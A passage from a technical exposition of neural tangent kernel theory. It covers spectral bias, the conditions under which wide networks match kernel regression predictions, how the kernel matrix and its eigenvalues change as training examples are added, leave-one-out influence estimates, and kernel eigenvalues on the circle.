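If each label is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected value of (v_iᵀy)² is 1 for every eigenvector, so random labels spread evenly across the eigenvectors on average. The top 100 eigenvectors out of 10,000 then hold about 1% of the squared length of the labels, and the rest is learned more slowly because the remaining eigenvalues are smaller. With a learning rate of 0.001, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 100 falls to about a third of its initial size in roughly 10 steps. Since λ0 is at most 1/2, the worst-case labels need at least 2,000 steps for the same reduction.

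The theorem does not cover these runs because the network was too narrow and the learning rate was too large. For n = 10,000, λ0/n² is at most 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the learning rate was at least 200,000 times λ0/n². The initialization scale was suitably small, since the vector of initial predictions had a length of about 0.7, compared with 100 for the vector of labels. The experiment tested only the order in which the three kinds of labels are learned, because Arora and colleagues did not plot the formula's predicted loss curves next to the measured ones.

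Jacot and colleagues had already made a more quantitative comparison. They used a network of width 10,000 to approximate the limiting kernel on 512 MNIST digits, and found that its top three eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenvector is almost constant across the digits, so a network should learn the average label about 42 times as fast as the component along the second eigenvector. When they followed training along the second eigenvector, the measured curve approached the predicted exponential as the width grew. To their surprise, narrower networks seemed to converge faster than wider ones. This fits their other observation that a narrow network's kernel grows during training, since a larger kernel means faster learning.

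Networks tend to learn components with large eigenvalues first, which is known as spectral bias. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) links the largest eigenvalues to shortcut features, which predict the labels in the training data but may fail elsewhere. A network can therefore fit the labels easily by learning a shortcut before it learns features that generalize.

### Larger steps and other losses

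The idealized sequence converges whenever η is below 2/λ_1. The theorem requires a much smaller learning rate because its proof must also control the real network. If ηλ_1 exceeds 2, the component along v_1 grows at every step and the formula predicts divergence. The theorem does not cover real networks in that case, because the kernel matrix may change.

Squared loss matters because its gradient vanishes once the predictions equal the labels, so the weights can stop moving. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss instead, which converts the output into a probability and penalizes a low probability for the correct class. This loss approaches zero as the output grows but is positive at every finite output. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves that the kernel therefore cannot stay close to its limit forever. If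 it did, its smallest eigenvalue would remain above some positive number, which would drive the outputs on the training inputs to infinity. The weights would then have to grow without bound, and the kernel would grow with them, contradicting the assumption.

Yu and colleagues prove that, however wide a finite network is, its kernel differs from the limit by at least λ0/(2n²) at some time during training, for some pair of inputs. This difference is tiny when n is large and may appear only after very long training. They say that wide networks stay close to the limit early on, and they leave the rate of divergence open. In their experiment on telling odd from even MNIST digits, the kernel of a network of width 500 kept moving away from its initial values over 100,000 passes through the data.

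### Beyond the training inputs

Theorem 4.1 describes the network's errors only on its n training inputs. To describe errors on all inputs, we replace the eigenvectors of the matrix with the eigenfunctions of the kernel, which are functions on the whole input space. Multiplying the kernel by an eigenfunction and averaging over the input distribution gives back the same function, scaled by its eigenvalue. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved that training proceeds separately along these eigenfunctions, each at a rate set by its eigenvalue. For inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, the functions that vary most slowly are the easiest to learn.

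Their result still measures the error at the training points. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, extended the description to the whole input space, for networks of any fixed depth, up to a stopping time T chosen in advance. Ignoring logarithms, accuracy ε in squared error requires a width of order T⁴/ε² and a number of examples of order T²/ε². For a fixed T, the width can grow in proportion to n, because the proof doesn't have to cover the time needed to fit the slowest components. But learning the component with eigenvalue σ requires T to be of order 1/σ, so the required width grows like 1/σ⁸. The proof also assumes a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU. The theorem does not apply after time T, and Bowman and Montúfar point to strong evidence that the kernel adapts to the target function later in training.

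### A linear model early in training

For some data the fast components are simple enough to describe directly. Random inputs in a high dimension d are almost at right angles to each other, with inner products t of order 1/√d. For small t, the kernel function is

h(t) = t/4 + t²/(2π) + smaller terms.

For two different inputs, the kernel is therefore close to a quarter of their inner product t plus a nearly constant term, since t² averages about 1/d. Its top eigenvectors are then approximately the constant pattern and the label patterns that are linear in the inputs. When the number of examples n is much larger than the input dimension d, their eigenvalues are of order n/d and the others are much smaller, so a network should fit the linear part of the labels first.

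*The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proved this for two-layer networks, including ReLU networks. Its theorem for training the first layer assumes random inputs of this kind and requires only that m and n both be at least of order d^(1+α), for some α between 0 and 1/4. The theorem compares the network with a linear model, both trained by gradient descent at learning rate η on a loss averaged over the examples. For a number of steps of order (d log d)/η, the mean squared difference between their predictions is at most a negative power of d. The agreement extends to new inputs from the same distribution, and any bounded labels are allowed. If the inputs vary substantially in every direction, the linear model has almost converged by the end of these steps.

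The network can be much narrower than the number of examples because the proof compares the matrix error with n/d instead of λ0. Hu and colleagues show that H(0) differs from the linear model's kernel matrix by at most order n/d^(1+α) in spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm of the difference is at least of order n/d, as large as the linear model's top eigenvalues, so a bound in that norm would be too weak to help. The spectral bound implies that the gap between the network's and the linear model's predictions grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, and it is still small after (d log d)/η steps. The theorem does not rule out the network leaving the kernel regime after that.

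One experiment used a network of width 256 with a smooth activation, trained on 20,000 random inputs of dimension 50 with labels generated by a small nonlinear network. The trained network has only 13,056 weights, so at least 6,944 eigenvalues of its kernel matrix are exactly zero, and results that require a positive smallest eigenvalue do not apply to it. Its training and test losses were still indistinguishable from those of the linear model for about 1,000 steps. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network's losses continued to fall.

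Networks with four hidden layers behaved similarly when trained to tell cats from horses in CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The test losses of a fully connected and a convolutional network nearly matched those of the linear model for about 1,000 steps. The networks began only then to fit the part of the labels that no linear function of the images can represent. With full-size CIFAR-10 images, the fully connected network still agreed well with the linear model early in training, but the convolutional network agreed with it for a shorter time.

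## Why the trained network predicts what kernel regression predicts

After unlimited training, a wide network and kernel regression with the NTK both fit every training label, so they agree on the training inputs. They could still disagree on a new input, because infinitely many functions fit the same n labels. In *On Exact Computation*, Arora and colleagues proved that a wide enough network makes nearly the same prediction as kernel regression on a new input.

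### The theorem

Theorem 3.2 concerns a ReLU network with L hidden layers, each of width m. All initial weights are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and every layer is trained by gradient flow (gradient descent with an infinitesimally small learning rate) on the squared loss for infinite time. The network's output is multiplied by a small constant ν, called the output multiplier.

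Let H* be the n by n matrix of NTK values between the training inputs for this architecture. In this section λ0 is the smallest eigenvalue of H*, which the theorem assumes to be positive. For a test input x of length 1, let k*(x) be the vector of its NTK values with the n training inputs, so that kernel regression predicts f_ntk(x) = k*(x)ᵀ(H*)⁻¹y. Write f_nn(x) for the trained network's prediction. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights,

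|f_nn(x) − f_ntk(x)| ≤ ε,

provided that 1/ν is a suitable polynomial in 1/ε and log(n/δ), and that m is at least a polynomial in 1/ν, L, 1/λ0, n and log(1/δ). The theorem does not give the degrees of these polynomials.

The output multiplier ν makes the initial output small without changing the kernel regression prediction. It multiplies every gradient by ν and therefore every kernel value by ν², which cancels between k*(x) and (H*)⁻¹. However, training at a given learning rate takes 400 times as long with ν = 0.05, the value Arora and colleagues used for their convolutional networks.

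### From kernel error to prediction error

Lemma F.1 converts errors in the kernel into an error in the prediction. It uses three bounds:

- ε_init bounds the size of the network's initial output on x and on every training input.
- ε_test bounds the distance between k*(x) and k_t(x), the vector of gradient inner products between x and the training inputs in the actual network at time t.
- ε_H bounds the distance between H* and the actual matrix H(t), and must be at most λ0/2.

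The last two bounds must hold at all times. The lemma then states that the two predictions differ by at most a constant times

ε_init + (√n/λ0) ε_test + (√n/λ0²) log(n/(ε_H λ0 ν)) ε_H.

To see where these terms come from, follow both predictions at x through training. Let u(t) be the network's predictions on the training inputs, and u*(t) those of kernel regression when gradient flow fits it from zero. By the chain rule,

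df_nn/dt = −ν² k_t(x)ᵀ(u − y) and df_ntk/dt = −ν² k*(x)ᵀ(u* − y).

Subtracting these equations and integrating over all of training gives

f_nn(x) − f_ntk(x) = f_0(x) − ν² ∫ (k_t(x) − k*(x))ᵀ(u − y) dt − ν² ∫ k*(x)ᵀ(u − u*) dt,

where f_0 is the network's initial output, including the multiplier.

The term f_0(x) is at most ε_init. In the integral containing k_t(x) − k*(x), the kernel error affects the prediction only while the network still makes errors on the training set. Since the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) is at least λ0/2, those errors shrink at least as fast as e^(−ν²λ0t/2). They start at order √n, so their integral over all time is at most of order √n/(ν²λ0). The factor ν² cancels, which leaves a bound of order (√n/λ0) ε_test. This bound grows with n because more examples make the initial error vector larger, and it grows as λ0 shrinks because the training errors can take longer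 to decay.

The remaining integral reflects an indirect effect. An error in H(t) pushes the network's training predictions u away from u*, and k*(x) carries that gap over to the test input. The gap follows

d(u − u*)/dt = −ν² H*(u − u*) + ν² (H* − H(t))(u − y).

The matrix error widens the gap for a time of order 1/(ν²λ0), until the training errors have decayed. The gap then takes a time of the same order to close, which is why λ0 appears squared.

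The printed proof is loose at this step. It drops the factor ‖k*(x)‖, which can be as large as (L+1)√n, as well as a square on the logarithm and the part of the gap that comes from the initial outputs. The lemma survives with small changes. The gap starts at u(0) and ends at zero, so integrating its equation over all time gives

ν² ∫ (u − u*) dt = (H*)⁻¹ [u(0) + ν² ∫ (H* − H(t))(u − y) dt].

The length of (H*)⁻¹k*(x) is at most √((L+1)/λ0), because the kernel matrix of the training inputs together with x has no negative eigenvalues. The prediction error is therefore at most

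|f_0(x) − k*(x)ᵀ(H*)⁻¹u(0)| + a constant times (√n/λ0)(ε_test + √((L+1)/λ0) ε_H).

The logarithm has disappeared, and the effect of the initial outputs is now a separate term.

A small λ0 strongly amplifies kernel errors, as an example with two training inputs shows. With the kernel h for first-layer training, labels of 1 and −1, and training inputs one degree apart, kernel regression gives the inputs coefficients of about 350 and −350. At a test input on the same circle, 30 degrees from the first training input and 31 degrees from the second, it predicts 2.13. Raising one entry of k*(x) by 0.001 changes this prediction by 0.35. Raising the off-diagonal entry of the kernel matrix by 0.001 instead changes the prediction to 3.28. If the training inputs are 60 degrees apart, the coefficients are 3 and −3, and neither error changes any prediction by more than about 0.003.

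### Why a deep network's kernel stays close

Theorem 3.1 and a union bound over all pairs of inputs show that the kernel error is small at initialization. The rest of the proof of Theorem 3.2 shows that the kernel changes little during training.

Arora and colleagues adapted two lemmas that Allen-Zhu, Li and Song proved in 2018. Suppose no weight matrix has moved by more than ω√m. The initial matrices have a size of order √m, so ω measures relative movement. Then the signals passing forward through the network change by at most order ωL^(5/2)√(log m), and the gradients passing backward change by at most order ω^(1/3)L²√(log m).

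The weaker exponent for the backward gradients comes from neurons that switch on or off. A disturbance of size ω switches the most neurons if it acts only on those whose inputs are closest to zero. To switch a fraction s of the layer this way, the disturbance must have size about s^(3/2), so at most a fraction of about ω^(2/3) can switch. Those neurons carry about that fraction of the backward signal's squared length, so the signal changes by about ω^(1/3).

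Small weight movement and fast training depend on each other, as they did in the two-layer proof, and a continuous-time version of the same induction avoids the circularity. Because the error decays fast, the total movement of each weight matrix is bounded by an amount that does not grow with m. The induction allows each matrix to move up to a limit of ω√m, which does grow with m, so for large enough m no matrix ever reaches the limit.

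Because the total movement does not grow with m, the relative movement ω shrinks like 1/√m. The bound on the change in the gradients then shrinks only like m^(−1/6), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the bound requires a network about 64 times as wide.

### What the initial output leaves behind

The term f_0(x) − k*(x)ᵀ(H*)⁻¹u(0) is the network's random initial function minus the kernel regression fit to that function's values on the training inputs. Training removes the initial function completely on the training inputs but only partly elsewhere.

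If the multiplier ν is not small, the remainder can be larger than kernel regression's prediction. For a network with one hidden layer, both layers trained, ν = 1, a single training input, and a test input at right angles to it, kernel regression predicts 0.16 times the label. In a very wide network, the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.96 over random initializations, so the trained network's prediction depends mostly on the random seed. With ν = 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.048.

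In the wide limit, the standard deviation of the remainder is at most ν√(L+1) for any training set, because the NTK is a sum of L + 1 kernels, one of which is the covariance of the initial output before scaling. The multiplier therefore does not have to shrink as a power of n or λ0.

*A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019) uses the linearity of kernel regression to isolate the same remainder and estimates how much it adds to the test error. The remainder can also be removed without a small multiplier. The experiments in *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) do this by keeping a copy of the initial network and subtracting its output during training and testing. Mirrored initialization also removes it, by giving every neuron a twin with the same input weights and the opposite output weight, so that the initial output is exactly zero.

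### An objection to the small multiplier

Kim, Lozano and Yang (2020), in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks*, argue that both 2019 papers fail if the initialization scale or the output multiplier shrinks as n grows. They reason that the weights of a wide network barely move, so its output stays near its initial value. If that value tends to zero, the network cannot fit its labels.

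Each neuron's weights move only slightly, but the movements of all m neurons add up to a change in output large enough to fit the labels. A smaller output multiplier ν shrinks the gradients, so the weights must move farther to produce the same change in output. The width in Theorem 3.2 accounts for this by depending on 1/ν. Nine of the ten convolutional architectures that Arora and colleagues trained with ν = 0.05 reached full training accuracy, but these experiments kept ν fixed, so they don't show what happens when ν shrinks as n grows.

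Kim and colleagues set the multiplier to 1 in their replacement theorem and still conclude that the network agrees with kernel regression on the labels y. The example with one training input contradicts this, because the network's prediction there varies by about 0.96 between initializations, however wide the network is. The revised formula they give for the training error handles this better by replacing y with y − u(0), which accounts for the initial outputs instead of requiring them to be small. The same substitution works at test inputs if one also adds f_0(x) to the kernel regression prediction.

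### One test input, a finite test set, and all inputs

Theorem 3.2 fixes the test input before drawing the random weights. The initializations that fail for one input may differ from those that fail for another, so the theorem does not imply that a single network is accurate everywhere.

A union bound extends the result to N test inputs if δ is replaced by δ/N. Since δ enters the conditions only through logarithms, N can be exponentially large. With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 test inputs, this replacement raises log(1/δ) from 4.6 to 13.8. Arora and colleagues combine this with the standard analysis of a held-out test set. The average loss on many fresh examples is close to the expected loss, and the network and the kernel predictor nearly agree on those examples, so their expected losses must also be close.

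That argument works most easily for a bounded loss. For squared loss, a rare input where the two functions differ hugely could dominate the average, and a test set might not contain it. Bounding the difference at every input rules this out, but a union bound cannot cover infinitely many inputs directly. The usual method is to apply the union bound to a fine grid and then show that neither function changes much between grid points. A grid with spacing r on the unit sphere in d dimensions needs at most about (3/r)^d points, and for fixed r the logarithm of that number grows only in proportion to d.

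The kernel itself is harder to control between grid points. A finite ReLU network's gradient jumps whenever the input crosses the boundary where a neuron switches on, so its kernel is not continuous in x.

Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ*, proved uniform convergence for two-layer ReLU networks with mirrored initialization and all weights trained. The network and kernel regression both start at zero and follow gradient flow for the same time. For a fixed training set and a wide enough network, with high probability their predictions differ by at most ε at all times and all inputs in a bounded region at once. The kernel converges in the same uniform sense. The theorem does not give the required width.

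From this they derived that the network and the kernel predictor have nearly the same excess risk, the mean squared distance between the learned function and the function behind the labels. They note that most earlier studies of generalization had assumed this step. If the two predictors differ only slightly everywhere and the kernel predictor's error is bounded, their squared errors also differ only slightly.

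*On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel* (2023) later extended uniform convergence to networks with more layers, and *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) proved it for standard random initialization, where the initial output is not zero.

The known rates for uniform convergence are slow. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* restates a bound for fully connected ReLU networks with mirrored initialization. Once the network is wide enough, its kernel differs from the NTK by at most a constant times

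r² m^(−1/12) √(ln m)

at all times and for all pairs of inputs of length at most r, where each input includes an extra coordinate equal to 1. Without the factor r², this expression is about 1.4 for 10,000 neurons and still about 0.53 for a trillion. These are upper bounds, so the actual difference may be much smaller.

### Infinite width and infinite time

Training reaches the kernel regression predictor only in the limit of infinite time. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues covers only finite training times, so it leaves open whether a network of fixed large width stays close to the kernel predictor forever. Yu and colleagues showed that with cross-entropy loss, a network can follow its kernel's predictions early in training and eventually diverge from them. With squared loss, the total movement of the weights stays finite even over infinite time, and Arora and colleagues used this to extend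 the result to the end of training for networks of finite width.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues took a different route in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019). They compared the network with its linearization, the model

f_lin(x) = f_0(x) + g(x) · (θ − θ(0)),

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at initialization. This model is linear in the weights θ but not in the input x. Gradient flow on it is exactly kernel regression with the network's initial kernel, plus the remainder from f_0.

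Arora and colleagues described this result, like that of Jacot and colleagues, as asymptotic and limited to finite training time. However, the version of the paper that Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) examined in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* has a theorem that covers all training times. For a wide enough network, it bounds the gap between the network and its linearization at a test input by a constant times 1/√m.

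Zhai and colleagues found two errors in the proof. It analyses a different scaling of the weights, and translating back to the theorem's scaling gives the first layer a learning rate that vanishes as the width grows, whereas the theorem gives every layer an ordinary one. The proof also relies on a bound on how fast the gradients change with the weights, and Zhai and colleagues give a counterexample to a step in it that changes only one bias. (A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input.)

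Starting the output weights at zero repairs the theorem. The gap is then at most of order m^(−1/2+a) for any a > 0, which is almost the original rate. The repaired proof covers training in which the examples have different weights that change over time, provided that these example weights converge to positive values. But it assumes that the activation function has a continuous derivative, so it excludes ReLU.

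### Explicit rates for one hidden layer

If the initial output is not small, a single network does not converge to the kernel predictor, but the distribution of its predictions over random initializations has a limit. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, measured how quickly a finite network approaches that limit. At a given test input and training time, the limit is a normal distribution whose mean is the prediction of kernel regression after the same training time and whose variance comes from the random initial function.

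They used the quadratic Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square difference that can be achieved by pairing draws from one distribution with draws from the other. For a network with one hidden layer and both layers trained on squared loss, they proved that the squared distance is at most of order (log m)/m, even for training times that grow as a power of m. At m = 10,000, this bounds the distance by about 0.03 times an unspecified constant.

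This is much faster than m^(−1/12), but the Wasserstein bound applies to the output at one test input, while the slower bound applies to the kernel at all inputs at once. Mosig García and colleagues also require the activation function and its derivative to be bounded and to change at a limited rate, and ReLU meets neither requirement.

### Classification losses

Training with cross-entropy loss eventually drives a network out of the kernel regime because no finite outputs minimize the loss when the labels give one class probability 1. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) identified two changes to training that give the loss a minimum at finite outputs and keep the network in the kernel regime.

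One change is to penalize the squared distance between the weights and their initial values. The other is to use strictly positive target probabilities, as in label smoothing, which replaces a target of 1 with about 0.9 and shares the rest among the other classes. With either change, a wide network stays within order (log m)^c/√m of its linearization at all times and for all inputs in a bounded region, where the constant c depends on the architecture. With positive targets and no penalty, this bound applies to networks that fix one class's output at zero. In other networks, adding the same number to every output leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the bound applies to the outputs after subtracting their average. The proof uses second derivatives with respect to the weights, so it applies to smooth activations but not directly to ReLU.

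The softmax function, which converts outputs into probabilities, must count as part of the loss in this analysis. If it counts as part of the network, the kernel changes during training even at large width.

With two classes and no penalty, the solution reduces to ordinary kernel regression on transformed labels. If the network has a single output for the log-odds of one class and the targets are 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is lowest when the log-odds on the training inputs are ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and −2.2. A wide network therefore predicts what kernel regression would predict from labels of 2.2 and −2.2, plus the same remainder from its initial function as before. As the targets move closer to 0 and 1, the magnitude of these labels grows without limit. The weights then have to move farther, so the network must be wider to stay close to its linearization.

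## How the kernel matrix changes as training examples are added

Each new training example adds a row and a column to the limiting kernel matrix H^∞, whose smallest eigenvalue λ0 falls or stays the same. The kernel regression predictor changes at almost every input.

### Adding one example

Let f_n be the kernel regression predictor for n inputs with labels y. Now add an input x′ with label y′, and let b be the vector of kernel values between x′ and the old inputs. The new matrix has H^∞ in its upper left corner, b along the new row and column, and h(1) = 1/2 in the last diagonal entry. The new predictor needs coefficients c for the old inputs and a coefficient c′ for x′ that satisfy

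H^∞c + c′b = y and bᵀc + c′/2 = y′.

The equation for the old labels gives c = (H^∞)⁻¹y − c′(H^∞)⁻¹b. Putting this into the equation for y′, and noting that bᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y is the old prediction f_n(x′), gives

c′ = r/s, where r = y′ − f_n(x′) and s = 1/2 − bᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹b.

The residual r is the old predictor's error on the new example. If the function values at all inputs were jointly normal with covariances given by h, then s would be the variance that remains at x′ once the values at the n old inputs are known. This variance is at most 1/2, and it is positive unless x′ is parallel to an old input.

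Writing k(x) for the vector of kernel values between x and the old inputs, the new predictor is

f_{n+1}(x) = f_n(x) + (r/s) g(x), where g(x) = h(xᵀx′) − k(x)ᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹b.

The function g is zero at every old input and equals s at x′, so the update corrects the error at x′ and keeps the fit to the old labels. At other inputs, the prediction changes in proportion to r/s. When s is small, the old inputs almost determine the value at x′, so a label that disagrees with that value requires a large correction to the function.

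After the update, the label complexity (the squared kernel norm of the predictor) is yᵀc + y′c′. Substituting the formulas for c and c′ shows that it has increased by r²/s, so it stays the same only if the old predictor already matched the new example's label exactly.

The smallest eigenvalue λ0 is the minimum of vᵀH^∞v over all unit vectors v. For the enlarged matrix, the minimum is over a larger set, which includes every old v with a zero appended, so λ0 cannot rise. It also cannot exceed s, because 1/s is a diagonal entry of the new inverse matrix, and no diagonal entry of the inverse exceeds its largest eigenvalue, 1/λ0. The largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix cannot fall, and neither can the second largest, the third largest and so on.

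In the kernel regime, a wide network whose initial output is zero ends at the same function, f_{n+1}, whether it trains on all n + 1 examples from scratch or continues from f_n, the function it learned from the first n. Either way, training moves the weights only along linear combinations of the gradients at the training inputs, and only one such combination fits all the labels.

### A third input on the circle

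Take the two inputs from before, at 0° and 60° on the unit circle, both with label 1. The kernel regression predictor has coefficients of 3/2 each and a label complexity of 3. Now add an input at 30°. Its kernel value with each old input is 0.361, so

- the old prediction there is 3 × 0.361 = 1.083,
- the leftover variance is s = 1/2 − 0.391 = 0.109, and
- λ0 falls from 0.333 to 0.066, whatever the new label is.

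If the new label is 1, the residual is −0.083 and the label complexity rises only from 3 to 3.06. If the new label is −1, the residual is −2.083 and the label complexity rises to 42.7. The table gives the predictions before and after the update.

| Test input | Two examples | Third label 1 | Third label −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.06 | 1.02 | −0.07 |
| 30° | 1.08 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 120° | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
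| 210° | −0.22 | −0.28 | −1.70 |

The label of −1 changes predictions far from the new input. The prediction at 210°, opposite the new input, moves by about −1.5 although the kernel value h is zero there. To fit the new label, the predictor gives the third input a coefficient of −19, so it must raise the old coefficients from 1.5 to 11.8 to keep fitting the old labels. These larger coefficients change the prediction at 210°.

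The lower λ0 also slows training. Its eigenvector is (0.46, 0.46, −0.76), where the entry for the middle input has the opposite sign to those for its neighbours. About 94% of the squared length of the labels (1, 1, −1) lies along this vector, compared with less than 1% for the labels (1, 1, 1). A network therefore fits three equal labels almost as if λ0 had not fallen, but when the middle label is −1, most of the error decays at rate 0.066.

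An even closer input has a larger effect. If x′ lies at a small angle θ from an old input, s is at most about θ/π, because that neighbour nearly determines the value at x′. If the only old input has label 1 and a new input one degree away has label −1, the label complexity rises from 2 to about 701.

### Removing an example

The update also works in reverse. Let P be the inverse of the kernel matrix for the whole training set. Any example can play the part of the last one added, so its diagonal entry P_ii is 1/s_i, where s_i is the leftover variance at x_i given all the other inputs. Its coefficient c_i is r_i/s_i, where r_i is the error that a predictor trained without example i would make on it. Dividing one by the other gives

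r_i = c_i/P_ii.

One matrix inversion therefore gives all n leave-one-out errors, each being the error on one example after training on the rest. For the three inputs with label 1, these errors are 0.39 at 0° and 60° but only −0.08 at 30°, which lies between the other two inputs.

Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, used this calculation to predict how a wide network changes when it is retrained without one of its examples. They studied the two-layer network of *Fine-Grained Analysis*, but added a penalty to the loss equal to λ/2 times the squared distance between the weights and their initial values. The corresponding kernel method is kernel ridge regression, which replaces H^∞ with H^∞ + λI and no longer fits the labels exactly. The formulas for removing an example keep the same form.

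Their main theorem bounds the difference between the predictions of the trained network and kernel ridge regression at a test input by a constant times ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. It requires a small initialization scale κ and a width of at least order n⁸/(κ²ε²δ⁴λ⁶). The penalty strength λ replaces λ0 because adding λI to the kernel matrix raises every eigenvalue by λ. If the predictions are bounded, the same conditions guarantee that the kernel formula gives the influence of each training example to within order ε. The influence of an example is the change in the loss on a test input after retraining without that example.

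To test this, Zhang and Zhang trained networks on 5,000 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR, removed single images and retrained. The predicted and actual influences agreed closely, and the agreement improved with width:

| | Width 10,000 | Width 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Pearson correlation | 0.977 | 0.996 |
| MNIST, rank correlation | 0.934 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR, Pearson correlation | 0.968 | 0.996 |
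| CIFAR, rank correlation | 0.858 | 0.961 |

These widths are far below what the theorem requires.

The standard way to estimate influence, which Koh and Liang introduced for neural networks in 2017, avoids retraining by using second derivatives of the loss at the end of training. Zhang and Zhang showed why it can fail. In the wide limit, the exact influence is approximately a product of three factors: the weight of example i's label in the test prediction, the error on the test input, and the leave-one-out error on example i. The standard method has the ordinary training error on example i in place of the leave-one-out error. Kernel ridge regression has a training error of λc_i, so the standard estimate is too small by the factor

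λP_ii = λ/(λ + s_i),

where P and s_i now include the penalty. With no penalty, the predictor fits every label exactly, and the method estimates that no example has any influence.

For the input at 30° with λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.38, so the standard method misses more than half of the influence. The factor is closest to 1 for inputs with many close neighbours, because their s_i is small. This agrees with Zhang and Zhang's finding that the method makes smaller relative errors for images in dense regions of the data. They also proved that, apart from a second-order term, the relative error is at least λ0/(λ0 + λ). In their experiments with λ between 1/16 and 16, this bound followed the actual error well.

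The update formula also helps explain which examples matter most. Zhang and Zhang sorted the training images into ten groups, from most harmful to most helpful, and measured how much each group added to the kernel norm of the predictor. The two extreme groups added the most. An example with a large r/s changes the predictions a lot, whether it helps or harms them, and adds a lot to the label complexity.

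With 40% of the labels flipped, the most influential images early in training mostly had correct labels. Images with flipped labels then came to dominate, but their share fell towards the end. One would expect this order if wrong labels lie mainly along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which training fits late.

### The eigenvalues of a growing matrix

As n grows, tracking the effect of each new example becomes impractical, but the spectrum as a whole settles into a pattern. The eigenvalues always sum to n/2, so each new example adds 1/2. The large eigenvalues grow in proportion to n, so it is natural to study H^∞/n.

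Let the inputs be independent draws from some distribution, and let q be any function of the input. Multiplying the vector of values q(x_1), …, q(x_n) by H^∞/n gives, in row i,

(1/n) Σ_j h(x_iᵀx_j) q(x_j).

As n grows, this sample average approaches the expected value of h(x_iᵀX) q(X), where X is a random input. The kernel's integral operator maps a function q to the function whose value at each x is the expected value of h(xᵀX) q(X). The eigenfunctions and eigenvalues of the kernel are those of this operator. They depend on the kernel and the distribution of the inputs, but not on n.

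Koltchinskii and Giné (2000), in *Random matrix approximation of spectra of integral operators*, proved that the eigenvalues of the matrix converge to those of the operator with probability 1 if and only if the squared kernel has a finite average over pairs of independent inputs. The kernel h meets this condition because its absolute value never exceeds 1/2. Convergence here means that the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two lists of eigenvalues tends to zero, after both lists are sorted and the shorter one is padded with zeros.

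Their theorem applies to the matrix with its diagonal set to zero, because a single input has probability zero under a continuous distribution, so the operator ignores the diagonal. For the kernel h, this makes no difference in the limit. Every diagonal entry of H^∞/n is 1/(2n), so removing the diagonal lowers every eigenvalue by 1/(2n), which goes to zero as n grows.

Rosasco, Belkin and De Vito (2010), in *On Learning with Integral Operators*, gave a short proof, with an explicit rate, that the eigenvalues of the matrix converge to those of the operator. The matrix acts on lists of n numbers and the operator on functions, so their difference is undefined. The proof replaces each with a new operator that has the same nonzero eigenvalues and acts on the space of functions with finite kernel norm. The operator that replaces the matrix is an average of n independent terms, one for each input,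 and its expected value is the other new operator. A version of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance between the two, and a classical inequality then shows that their eigenvalues differ by no more than the operators do.

Their result implies that, for the kernel h, every eigenvalue of H^∞/n lies within √(2τ/n) of the corresponding operator eigenvalue with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ). This bound does not depend on the input dimension d. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the bound is about 0.033.

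This is accurate enough for the largest eigenvalues but not the smallest. An error of 0.033 in H^∞/n is an error of about 330 in H^∞, but the smallest eigenvalue, λ0, is at most 1/2. Convergence of the spectrum therefore describes only the components that a network learns quickly, and λ0 needs a separate argument.

The eigenvectors converge too, but only in groups. Rosasco and colleagues showed that the space spanned by the top eigenvectors approaches the space spanned by the top eigenfunctions, with an error of order 1/√n divided by the gap between the last eigenvalue in the group and the next one. If the gap is small, eigenvectors computed from the sample can easily mix eigenfunctions from both sides of it.

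### The operator's eigenvalues on the circle and the sphere

For inputs spread uniformly around the circle, we can compute the operator's eigenvalues exactly. The kernel depends only on the angle φ between two inputs, so the eigenfunctions are the constant function and the waves cos(kφ) and sin(kφ) for frequencies k = 1, 2, 3, …. The eigenvalue for frequency k is the average of h(cos φ) cos(kφ) over the circle. This gives 1/8 for k = 1,

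(k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k,

and zero for every odd k from 3 upwards.

| Frequency k | Eigenvalue | Learning time relative to k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1013 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.1250 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0563 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0 | infinite |
| 4 | 0.0077 | 16 |
| 6 | 0.0031 | 41 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 120 |

The five eigenfunctions with frequencies 0, 1 and 2 account for 93% of the sum of the eigenvalues. For a large sample, the corresponding five eigenvalues of H^∞ therefore add up to about 0.46n, and all the others together add up to about 0.04n.

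The zeros come from the symmetry of the kernel. We can write

h(t) = t/4 + t arcsin(t)/(2π),

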